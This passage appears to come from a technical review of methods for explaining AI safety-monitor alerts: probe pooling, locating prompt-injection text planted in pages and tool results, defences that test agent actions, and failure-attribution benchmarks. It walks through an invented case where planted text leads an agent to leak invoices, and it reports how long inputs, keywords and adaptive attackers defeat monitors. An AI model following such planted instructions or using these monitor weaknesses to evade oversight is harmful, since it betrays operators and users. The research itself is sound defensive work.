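An attention probe learns a second list of weights, q, which sets how much each token counts. If tokens 4 and 5 get 10% of the weight each and the last two tokens get 40% each, the result is −0.9 and there is no alert. A token's contribution is its weight times its score, so the reviewer needs both numbers.

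Some probes pool the activations across tokens before scoring them. With mean pooling, a linear probe gives the same score as it would by scoring each token first and then averaging. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) also tests a rule that takes the maximum of each activation dimension separately. The pooled values may then come from many different tokens, so the score can't be traced to a single token.

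### Why the highest-scoring token may not be the cause

A language model computes the activations at each token from that token and the tokens before it. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a safety monitor that runs alongside a model as it writes, therefore treats the score at a token as an assessment of all the text up to and including that token. The words responsible for a high score may come much earlier than the token that received it.

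*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this with two transcripts that differ only in whether the opening instructions give the model a deceptive or an honest persona. The paper colours each token by its deception score. Because the scored words are the same in both transcripts, any difference in colour must come from the persona. A reviewer who saw only the deceptive version might study the red words without finding the cause.

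In the invented invoice run, a probe might give its highest scores to the outside address in the tool call at step 8. The reviewer would then know which tokens raised the score, but not whether the agent got the address from the supplier's page, as in the original version, or from the request, as in the false alarm about the accountant.

Attention weights are even easier to misread. They show how much weight an attention probe gives each token, but since they are never negative, they can't show whether a token raised or lowered the probe's score. McKenzie and colleagues plot each token's weight and score separately for two prompts. In the first, which the probe classifies as high-stakes, "money" and "launder" have high weights and high scores. In the second, which it classifies as low-stakes, "jammer" has a high score, but most of the weight falls on "research" and "purposes", so a display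 of the weights alone would highlight those two harmless words.

An investigator can look behind a highlighted token by dividing its score among the earlier tokens. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, do this for probes that recognise relations, such as the one between a bridge and the river it crosses. Their method, TokenScore, uses the model's attention heads, which are the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. What a head delivers is a sum with one term for each source token, so the score of a linear probe that reads the heads also splits into one term per token:

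TokenScore(j) = Σₘ Δwₘ · cₘ(j)

Here cₘ(j) is what token j contributes to the probe's m-th input, and Δwₘ is that input's weight for the predicted relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the alternatives. In a sentence about a bridge, "crosses the river" and "Bridge" got high values. Popovič and Färber inspected examples by hand and judged that TokenScore picked out the relevant words more often than the model's plain attention weights did.

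TokenScore explains the probe's decision, not the model's own computation. It also traces information back only one step, because the information an attention head collects from a token may have come from an earlier token. Investigators can use similar arithmetic to divide a score among internal features instead of tokens.

### Judgements that need the whole text, and probes that fire on keywords

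McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes interactions, in which the model's output could have serious consequences. They used synthetic texts for training and tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical dialogues, mental-health posts and tool use. Probes that used attention, softmax or mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them, and probes that used only the last token did consistently badly. The researchers write that this is probably because the label often depends on every token of the conversation. When it does, there may be no short passage that explains the monitor's score.

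The maximum and the rolling means nearly matched the best methods on one medical dataset, perhaps because specific words decide the label there. Specific words can also mislead a probe. In one test the researchers wrote by hand, someone asks whether it was wrong to use the emergency exit to pick up a food delivery. The attention probe classified this as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when the researchers deleted "emergency". A reviewer can run the same check on a highlighted word with one more pass through the model.

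*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes many such false alarms to the pooling rule. The paper's probes mainly target harmful requests about chemical and biological weapons, where legitimate experts and attackers use the same vocabulary. The training labels cover whole exchanges and don't mark which words are harmful. With softmax or maximum pooling, a probe can fit these labels by giving very high scores to a few telling words. In earlier work, adding harmless text from the same fields to the training data had not solved the problem.

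Their alternative averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens at every position, then scores the exchange as the mean of the eight highest averages. During training, a second loss term penalises uneven scores among the suspicious-looking 16-token windows, but only in harmless exchanges. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges too made detection slightly worse, since real evidence can be spread over separate passages.

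The eight windows cover between 23 and 128 tokens, depending on how much they overlap, so they locate a passage rather than a single word. The overlap also makes the rule less strict than it sounds, because a single extreme token is part of 16 windows and could account for all eight by itself.

The new probe improved the detection rate by 35.55% at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with strong baselines that also score text as it arrives. On the biological tests with Llama-3.1-8B, a summary measure of detection at low false-positive rates rose from 65.35 to 82.15. Pooling the top eight windows accounted for 13.48 points of that gain, and the penalty accounted for the rest.

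He and colleagues then tested the effect of keywords by generating 448 clearly innocent prompts that placed 64 alarming terms in contexts such as crossword clues, typo corrections and geography questions. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biological tests. The probes were compared by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. On two models, the new probe beat the softmax-weighted version by 1.53 and 2.66 points, compared with 0.81 and 0.70 points on the ordinary tests. The new pooling therefore helps most when keywords are the problem, but much of the problem remains.

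The token-by-token examples are consistent with this. When a novelist asks for believable names for fictional diseases, "Neo-Ebola" triggers the older probe but not the new one. However, most of the probes still flag players who ask for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Long professional conversations full of technical terms also remain difficult, because scores stay high for whole passages.

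Keyword errors are more common on some tasks than on others. Popovič and Färber compared TokenScores with the words most typical of each relation. By their deliberately strict test, only 5.3% to 7.7% of the probe's errors, depending on the model, seemed to come from relying on keywords.

### Long inputs

Agent trajectories are long, and length changes which pooling rules work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, and chose the thresholds on short prompts too. They tested the probes on attack requests placed before, after or inside large amounts of code, and on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

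| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention weights | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax pooling on a probe trained with attention pooling | 0.0% | 43.97% |

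A made-up example shows why the first two fail. Suppose that each of an attack's 100 tokens scores 4 and each of the other 900,000 tokens scores −2. The mean is then −1.999, almost the same as the −2 it would be without the attack. Attention has the same problem, but only in longer prompts. If each attack token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, the attack has 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 2% in a prompt of 900,000.

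MultiMax adds up the maximum token scores from several scoring heads, each with its own weights, so a high total can trace back to several separate tokens. Harmless tokens around an attack don't lower a maximum, but a longer text has more chances of containing a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million passed the threshold by chance, 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm about 0.1% of the time and 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

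The maximum of rolling means strikes the best balance in the table among the probes trained only on short prompts. It also identifies a ten-token window to inspect. Attention pooling did about as well after training on long prompts, but that made training 22 times as expensive.

These results are for whole prompts, so a probe that fires on ordinary code in a prompt that also contains an attack counts as correct. The MultiMax variant in the last row flags 44% of harmless long prompts. It would probably have flagged many of the attack prompts even without the attack, and in those cases the tokens it points the reviewer to may not be part of the attack.

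### Probes trained on marked passages

A probe that learns only from labels on whole texts has no direct reason to score the right tokens. Researchers can instead mark the passages that matter and train on those. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did this for hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and citations in long answers and label each one as supported or not. The probe then learned by minimising

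L = (1 − ω) Σₜ cₜ · E(yₜ, pₜ) + ω Σₛ E(yₛ, max pₜ in s)

where yₜ and yₛ are the labels of token t and marked span s, pₜ is the probe's probability for the token, cₜ gives extra weight to tokens inside a span, and E is a penalty for confident wrong predictions. The first sum teaches the probe about every token, and the second requires only one high score in each fabricated span. The setting ω moves from 0 to 1 during training, so the second sum gradually takes over.

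The marked spans are often longer than the error. In "born in 2002", for example, only the "02" may be wrong. A well-trained probe may therefore highlight just those digits, and the reviewer then has to read the surrounding text to find the claim.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusts the model slightly reached 0.90. A method that measures how much the meaning of the model's answers varies reached 0.71. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the adjusted version finds about 70% of the fabricated ones. In a hypothetical answer with 50 entities, five of them fabricated, it would flag three or four of the fabricated entities and four or five supported ones. Liang and Wang (2025) trained a non-linear probe on the same kind of labels in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*. It had a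 precision of 0.89 but found only 57% of the fabrications, compared with 53% for their linear probe.

AUC and recall don't measure how closely a highlight matches the boundaries of the passage. Obeso and colleagues score each marked entity by its highest-scoring token, so the evaluation supplies the boundaries. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a separate probe to find the boundaries by predicting whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it. A second probe predicts whether the resulting entity is fabricated.

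The labels also limit what the scores can mean. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Some errors have no span to mark, because each name is real and only the relation between the names is false. Similarly, the files and the address in the invoice leak are both real, and sending the files there is wrong only because the company never asked for it.

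Harmful text needs a different kind of label, one that marks where the harm begins. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark whose makers read each response one sentence at a time, along with everything before it, and marked where the text became unsafe. An earlier dataset had marked every content word in a harmful sentence as harmful, which the report describes as unreliable for finding that point.

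Monitors that check text as it is being written typically stop at the first alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026) evaluates such monitors by counting a response as unsafe if they trigger at any point, which amounts to maximum pooling with the first token to cross the threshold as the pointer. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) measures how late that crossing comes in 813 unsafe responses. Its probe, ToRA, had a median delay of 5 tokens when false alarms were limited to 5%, and 8.3 tokens when they were limited to 1%. At the 1% limit, its exact-hit rate was 50.2%, compared with 43.3% for a dedicated guard model. The guard model raises an alarm only after two unsafe tokens in a row, which may explain part of the difference.

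In a small pilot without labels for the starting point, ToRA still detected 85% of the unsafe responses, but with a median delay of 25 tokens. These labels therefore seem to help ToRA locate the starting point more than they help it detect unsafe responses. SingProbe had a higher AUC than ToRA on the SingProbe benchmark (98.6 against 92.8). But *Run One, Get Two* reports that the same language model labelled both that benchmark and SingProbe's training data, so some of the lead may come from labelling patterns that the two datasets share.

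## Finding the input that changed the agent's behaviour

An agent's record can contain dozens of documents, web pages and tool results, and any of them may have changed what the agent did. To block the outside source, an operator has to know which one it was. In the invented invoice run, the monitor reacted to the outside address at step 8, but the address came from the supplier's page at step 4.

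Investigators can look for passages that seem planted, or they can remove or weaken an input and check whether the agent still proposes the same action. Most of the research concerns prompt injection.

### Finding planted text in three stages

In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for finding the planted part of a text already known to be contaminated. They assume that a planted prompt has two components, an instruction and the data it uses. On the supplier's page, the instruction is to send the invoices and the data is the outside address.

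In the first stage, PromptLocate splits each sentence into segments. It represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning, and starts a new segment where the embeddings of two neighbouring words differ too much. Whole sentences can be too coarse because planted text may begin in the middle of one, and single words contain too little information for a detector to classify.

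The second stage looks for segments that contain instructions. Its detector is a language model told to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, something in the text has probably diverted it. Jia and colleagues trained this detector on fragments as well as whole texts, but it still missed 63% of contaminated segments when it checked segments one at a time.

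PromptLocate therefore tests groups of segments. It searches for the shortest opening stretch of the text that triggers the detector and marks its last segment. Suppose there are eight segments and the instruction becomes recognisable at the fifth. The detector passes the first four segments, then flags the first six, then flags the first five, so three checks are enough. PromptLocate then removes the marked segment and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text.

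The detector tends to overlook planted data, because an address by itself doesn't tell a model to do anything. The third stage relies on the data coming after the instruction and fitting badly with the surrounding text. It computes

CIS(j) = log P(R | c) − log P(R | c, D)

where D is the text from just after the instruction up to segment j, R is the text that follows D, and c is the user's instruction plus the clean text that came before. A small language model supplies the probabilities. A positive value means that R is less likely with D in front of it, so D is probably foreign to the page. PromptLocate marks the shortest D with a positive value, provided that the detector accepts the remaining text. If no D qualifies, it marks everything up to the next instruction or the end of the text, which may include innocent material.

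On seven published attacks against short language tasks, the overlap between the text PromptLocate marked and the planted text averaged 0.94 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leave-one-out and Shapley values, applied to the same segments, scored between 0.21 and 0.78, even though they used the attacked model's own probabilities, which PromptLocate doesn't need. Jia and colleagues give two reasons for the lower overlap. It is hard to choose a cut-off for the attribution scores, and those scores are less informative when a planted prompt derails a task without getting the model to do what the prompt asks.

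They also tested PromptLocate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text reaches an agent through its tool results. The overlap was 0.96 on banking tasks and between 0.81 and 0.87 on travel, office and Slack messaging tasks. On the Slack tasks, PromptLocate found only 73% of the planted words, but removing those cut the attacks' success rate from 0.92 to 0.05. A reviewer who only needs to know which page to block can tolerate missing words.

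Testing groups helps most when an attacker spreads one prompt over several inputs. In a test with product reviews, each of 30 products had seven genuine reviews and three that together formed a planted prompt. When the detector judged reviews one at a time, it missed 32% of the planted reviews and wrongly flagged 44% of the genuine ones under one type of attack. With PromptLocate's second and third stages, these figures fell to 2% and 1%.

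PromptLocate takes about 11 seconds per text on a modest graphics processor and 5.8 seconds on a fast one. Almost all of that time goes to the second stage, but because that stage uses binary search, the time grows more slowly than the text's length: a text of 76 words took 10 seconds and one of 356 words took 22. The operator runs PromptLocate only on texts that a detector has already flagged, so an attack that gets past the detector never reaches it. Planted falsehoods are also a problem, because if the supplier's page merely listed a false bank account number, there would be no instruction to find.

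### Web pages

Attacks on web pages can work without an explicit instruction, for example through a second copy of a form that collects personal data. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether each part of a page belongs there. It first extracts eight kinds of element that attackers have used, including forms, pop-ups, comments and code that alters pixels. It finds most of them by their code patterns and uses a language model to find pop-ups. A second model then compares each element with the rest of the page. It checks, among other things, whether the element duplicates another, pressures the reader or asks for sensitive data without a good reason.

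In a test on 3,698 attacked pages and 1,252 clean ones, WebSentinel classified 99.1% correctly. The overlap between the elements it marked and the planted ones averaged 0.987, compared with 0.173 for PromptLocate. Part of PromptLocate's low score comes from the detector that ran before it, which flagged at least 95% of the pages in four of the five clean groups. But PromptLocate also did badly on the attacked pages, averaging between 0.03 and 0.44 depending on the attack.

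When WebSentinel did not compare elements with the rest of the page, the share of attacked pages it missed rose from 1.2% to 49.7% on the largest set. Including the page takes a lot of computation, so the system first strips out menus, scripts and other irrelevant material. This cuts the text by a factor of 11 and the running time by a factor of 6 without reducing accuracy. Forum and issue-tracker pages without attacks still had about 30 elements to check on average.

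The eight kinds of element match the five attacks in the test, so the high accuracy may not carry over to attacks of other kinds. For instance, an instruction in an ordinary paragraph of the supplier's page would not belong to any of the eight kinds, which include forms and pop-ups.

Both methods can find planted text that had no effect. On AgentDojo's office tasks, the planted instructions in the PromptLocate study succeeded only about 23% of the time, but the method is designed to mark all of them. To explain an alert, the investigator also has to know whether the agent acted on the text.

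### Removing an input and checking the next action

In the invoice run, the investigator can delete the supplier's page from the record and let the agent continue without it. The monitor's score then drops from 0.94 to 0.10, so the page's leave-one-out attribution is 0.84. This is good evidence that the agent would not have leaked the files without the page. But deleting the invoices would also lower the score, because the agent would have nothing to send, even though the invoices are not the source of the attack.

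The systems *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) make comparisons of this kind while an agent is running. They check only the next action, which takes less computation than re-running the rest of the trajectory.

| System | Unit of attribution | Comparison | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
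| CausalArmor | One tool result | Probability of the proposed action with and without the result, set against the same difference for the user's request | One batch of n + 2 scoring runs on a small model for n tool results, only before risky actions |
| AttriGuard | One tool call | Whether the agent proposes an equivalent call after reading a weakened version of all tool results | One more agent call per step with tool calls, plus rewriting and sometimes a judge |
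| AgentSentry | The point between a tool result and the next action | Whether the proposed action survives the removal of suspect passages | Two to four dry runs at each point |

CausalArmor acts when the agent is about to do something with serious effects, such as sending a message or writing a file. For each input X it computes

Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

where Y is the proposed action, C is everything the agent has read, and |Y| is the length of the action in tokens. It flags any tool result whose Δ is larger than that of the user's request. An operator can add a margin to flag more. For the email at step 8, removing the request to summarise invoices should make little difference to the probability, while removing the page should make a large one.

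After flagging a result, CausalArmor has another model remove the instructions from it, blanks out the agent's later reasoning and asks the agent to choose again. In tests on DoomArena, where an attacking model adapts its text to the conversation, this reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The agent's success rate on harmless tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and the tasks took 38% longer.

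AttriGuard keeps all the inputs but rewrites them to read less like instructions. It turns code-like structures into plain prose and commands into descriptions, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text contains a request to send the report. The rewriting should preserve facts such as names and amounts. The agent then chooses its next action again from the rewritten history. If it proposes the same tool with the same details, the original call goes ahead. If the details differ, a judge model compares the call with the user's task. If the agent doesn't propose the tool again, AttriGuard blocks the call.

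He et al. report that no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard, across four standard attack types and four agent models. When attackers could see the defence's reactions and revise their text up to 200 times, they succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama-3.3-70B. The defence roughly tripled the average running time, from 11 to 32 seconds on the Gemini model. AttriGuard identifies the tool call that depended on outside text. To find which page the text came from, an investigator would have to weaken the inputs one at a time.

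AgentSentry identifies the specific passages that changed the agent's behaviour. After each tool result, it runs the agent once with the user's real request and once with a fixed question about whether the retrieved content is meant to control the agent. If the answer quotes such passages, AgentSentry removes them and repeats both runs. It raises an alarm if the removal makes the agent drop both its pending action and the action the question revealed. It also compares results over three successive points and keeps a record of earlier suspicious actions, because an instruction read early in a run may take effect only several steps later.

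CausalArmor and AttriGuard leave the agent's earlier reasoning and actions in place while they test an input. In the invoice run, the plan and the drafted message repeat the page's instructions by step 8, so removing the page alone might change little, just as removing one of two identical documents does. Testing the first action after the page gives a clearer answer. Kim and colleagues found a related effect. When they cleaned the flagged inputs but left the agent's later reasoning visible, the average attack success rate was 1.75%, compared with 0.29% when they also blanked out the reasoning.

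Zhang and colleagues ran all three systems on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. The attack column averages three types of attack.

| System | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks with an intervention | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.2% | 0% | 78.4% |
| CausalArmor | 12.2% | 57.7% | 71.1% |
| AttriGuard | 4.2% | 25.8% | 73.2% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 2.1% | 76.3% |

These figures come from AgentSentry's developers, and the other two systems did worse here than in their own papers, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The results also measure how well the systems stop attacks, not how accurately they identify the input responsible. A system that deleted every tool result would also stop these attacks, but a reviewer would not learn where they came from.

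### Influence and authority

The high intervention rates on harmless tasks point to a more basic problem, which is that legitimate work also depends on tool results, as Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Influence Is Not Authority*. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The transfer can't happen without that number, so the tool result strongly influences it. But the tool result only supplied a detail, because the user had already chosen Alice. If a planted instruction redirects the money to Mallory, that outside text influences the transfer just as strongly, but it has no authority to choose who gets the money.

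Ordinary tests of defences can't separate the two, because the outside text, the action and the user's permission all change together when an attack begins. Ahad and colleagues therefore built 24 matched cases involving payments, emails, calendar invitations and Slack accounts. In each case they kept the permission and the exact action fixed and changed only whether one necessary detail came from the user's request or a legitimate tool result. They then subtracted the tool results' influence from the request's, as CausalArmor does, so a lower value looks more like an attack. For comparison, they also scored a version in which the action was unauthorised.

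| | Scored by Llama-3.3-70B | Scored by Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change when the detail moves from the request to a tool result | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average change when the action becomes unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases where the decision changed among authorised versions, threshold of zero | 20 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Unauthorised actions caught when the threshold allows no false alarms | 12 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

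The harmless change made all 24 cases look more like attacks with both scoring models, and on average it moved the score about twice as far as the loss of authorisation did. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 with Gemma. Unauthorised actions looked worse on average than authorised ones that used a tool result, so the score contains some information about attacks, but no threshold separated the two groups cleanly.

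The cases are artificial, and Ahad and colleagues had no code for CausalArmor's measure, so they reconstructed it from its description. But two other results make the objection harder to dismiss. In 25 harmless AgentDojo tasks, the user's request had more influence than the tool results in 75% of the relevant decisions where the user had supplied the necessary detail, but in only 17% of those where the agent had to look it up. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, CausalArmor intervened in more than half of the harmless tasks.

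A false flag from CausalArmor often does little damage, because the system cleans the text and lets the agent try again. In the same test, the agent's completion rate for harmless tasks was only about 7 percentage points lower than without a defence. A false flag is more serious for a reviewer, because it could start an investigation of an innocent source, such as the tool result that supplied Alice's account number.

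AttriGuard's design partly answers the objection. He and colleagues distinguish information from control, and their rewriting is meant to preserve an account number while weakening an order to pay someone. When Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard on their matched cases, however, it blocked 47% of the authorised actions and 36% of the unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions more often. The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it saw, compared with 66% of the authorised ones. But more of the unauthorised calls had reappeared exactly in the second run, and those calls passed without reaching the judge.

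AttriGuard did better in tests on complete runs. Ahad and colleagues ran 14 ordinary tasks repeatedly, some with outside text that conflicted with the user's request. With conflicting text, AttriGuard reduced the unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70. The researchers had predicted that it would also reduce authorised outcomes more when the text conflicted with the request than when it agreed, but the reduction was larger when the text agreed. The agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of the 13 blocks on unauthorised actions, but after none of the nine blocks on authorised actions.

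Another approach adds explicit rules about what is allowed. Ahad and colleagues tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that finds the influential text and then applies written rules to it. When the outside text agreed with the request, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged every action, authorised or not. AgentSentry also checks permissions separately. After an alarm, it allows an action only if policy permits the tool and either trusted information or the cleaned text supports the sensitive details. Ahad and colleagues did not test AgentSentry on their matched cases.

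A reviewer can make the same separation by hand. In the false-alarm version of the invoice run, the request tells the agent to send the files to the company's accountant. If the agent has to look up the address in a contact list, deleting that list could lower the score as much as deleting the supplier's page did in the original run. The two runs differ in the request, which in the original asked only for an email to the manager. The reviewer can use the drop in the score to find the input, but has to compare the action with the request to decide whether anything went wrong.

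Some requests leave too much open for that comparison to work. An example from He et al. is a user who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker only has to add an item, because the user has let the file decide what the agent does. AttriGuard treats such cases as out of scope and excludes them from its tests, along with attacks that only change the agent's written answers. The operator has to prevent attacks like the to-do list one by restricting who can edit the file or which actions the agent can take without asking.

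## Finding the responsible step by reading the record

After tracing the planted instruction to the supplier's page, the company still has to find where its agent went wrong and which step to restart from. The investigator often has only the finished trajectory to work from, because re-running an agent takes time and money and the web page may have changed since. Researchers call the search for the responsible step "failure attribution". Most of their work concerns agents that gave a wrong answer or failed to fix a program, so it applies only indirectly to security alerts.

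Their usual test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents that had to browse the web, read files and write code. For each run, human annotators marked the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for the 126 runs by teams that an algorithm assembled, which have at most ten steps each, and the 58 runs by a hand-crafted team, which can have more than a hundred.

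### Which step counts as the right answer

In Who&When, the right answer is the decisive step, but other groups use other rules. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the origin instead, which is the earliest step at which the state of the run deviated in a way that led to the failure. The origin can come before the decisive step. In the invented invoice run, the state arguably deviates at step 4, when the planted text enters the agent's record, even though fetching the page was not an error.

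*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking into account who was responsible for catching mistakes. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent responsible for verifying facts misses it, the label goes to the verification step, because the run could have recovered until then. If the company had a second agent check outgoing messages, and that agent approved the one drafted at step 7, the label would move from the plan at step 5 to the approval.

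*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu et al., 2026) labels every error that contributes to the failure and that the agent doesn't correct later. An error counts even if fixing it alone wouldn't have rescued the run, because several errors often combine to cause a failure and annotators can't test what would have happened without a given error. An investigator who wants a single step can take the first of these uncorrected errors. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) labels the first anomalous step, which may be merely wasteful.

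| Rule | Step to find | Label in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed | Step 5 |
| *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | The earliest deviation that led to the failure | Arguably step 4 |
| Chen and colleagues | The point at which failure becomes inevitable | Step 5, or a later check that should have caught the plan |
| Yeh and colleagues | Every uncorrected error that contributes to the failure | Steps 5 to 8 |
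| Liu and colleagues | The first anomalous step, harmless or not | Step 2 |

All of these rules except the last are for runs that failed, so they apply to the invoice run only if the leak counts as a failure.

Annotators can also disagree under a single rule. Chen and colleagues found that agreement between independent annotators was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The task is hard partly because nobody can tell from a record whether an error was beyond repair. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, calls an error "unrecoverable" only if its researchers never saw the agent recover from it.

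### Asking a language model for the step

Who&When tests three ways of using a language model as the judge. In the all-at-once procedure, the model reads the whole trajectory and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads one step at a time, decides after each whether the decisive error has occurred, and stops at the first yes. In binary search, it decides which half of the trajectory contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. According to Yeh and colleagues, even the best reasoning models in that study found the right step less than 15% of the time.

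The procedures would tend to go wrong in different places. On the invoice run, a step-by-step judge might stop at step 2 because it hasn't yet seen the agent correct the wrong folder. A binary search might first choose steps 6 to 10, where the files leave the company, and could then never return to step 5. An all-at-once judge sees the whole record but must pick one step from a long text.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated the comparison on all 184 runs with newer models. With GLM-5.2 as the judge, the results were:

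| Procedure | Right agent | Right step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |

The all-at-once procedure was best at naming the agent and worst at naming the step. Naming the agent is easier because there are fewer agents than steps. In a 20-step run with four agents that each take five steps, a random guess finds the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 5% of the time. A judge that picks the wrong step also still gets the agent right if the same agent took both steps. The invoice run has only one agent, so a judge would always name the right agent, but that wouldn't help locate the step.

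Many wrong answers are near misses, so a reviewer who also reads the neighbouring steps will find the error more often than the exact score suggests. However, most runs have ten steps or fewer. In a ten-step run, always guessing step 5 lands within three steps of the error for seven of its ten possible positions.

### What a fuller record adds

The Who&When records contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions, messages and other context they received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such logs. They therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs by three agent systems. It includes the complete input to every step, the tool logs and a description of how each system works.

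Their best method for reading a finished record was itself an agent that looked up relevant parts of the trajectory as needed. It named the right agent in 65.9% of the runs and the right step in 30.3%. Step-level accuracy fell to 23% without the system descriptions, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without either. Agent-level accuracy fell less, to 54%, so missing inputs hurt the search for the exact step most.

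In the invoice run, a log of only the agent's output would show a plan to send files to a stranger but not the page that suggested it. A reviewer could still label step 5, but might conclude that the agent had thought of the leak by itself.

On TraceElephant, all-at-once prompting found the right step 28.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for step-by-step and 12.9% for binary search. This is the reverse of the order in Deng and colleagues' test, so an operator can't assume that the procedure that did best on one set of records will do best on another. The judge in these TraceElephant tests also knew the correct answer to the agents' task, which the investigator of a real alert rarely does. Without that answer, the searching agent's step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

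### Training on errors that somebody planted

Labelling errors by hand is slow, so several groups create failures whose cause they already know. *AgenTracer* describes a pipeline that produces labelled failures by replaying failed runs with changes and by inserting faults with a program. The resulting model, AgenTracer-8B, started as the small open model Qwen3-8B. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that it was trained on about 2,500 failures with labelled steps, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

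Liu and colleagues took successful trajectories and altered one step in each, for example by giving a tool the wrong parameters or adding a pointless loop. They then had a language model continue the run in a way consistent with the error. Their dataset, TrajBench, has 63,484 trajectories, half of them normal. They used it to train TrajAD, a version of Qwen3-4B, to detect anomalous trajectories and identify the first bad step.

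Liu and colleagues noticed that models could score about 71.5% on localization by guessing the step's number without identifying the error. They therefore counted an answer as correct only if it also described the error in roughly the right words. By this measure, TrajAD scored 53.75%, compared with 5.54% for the same model without the training. A model trained without any tasks in simulated physical environments scored 38.25% on those tasks, compared with 52.54% for a model trained on every kind of task. The two models were almost equally accurate at detecting that something was wrong. An operator whose agents do unfamiliar work could therefore have a monitor that still raises the right alerts but points to the wrong steps.

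*Who&When Pro*, from July 2026, applies the idea on a larger scale, with 12,326 failed trajectories that include images and video as well as text. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the cases where the run then fails. The label therefore doesn't depend on an annotator's opinion of what would have happened.

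However, planted errors can be easy to spot from their wording alone. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a simple classifier that uses only the words of one step at a time, so it can't compare a step with anything earlier in the run. They tested it on two text systems in *Who&When Pro* that record the agent's reasoning. It found the injected step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95.2% of the smolagents runs. Language models without special training found far fewer of the errors in the ALFAgent runs: 58.8% for GPT-4.1, 57.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.3% for o3.

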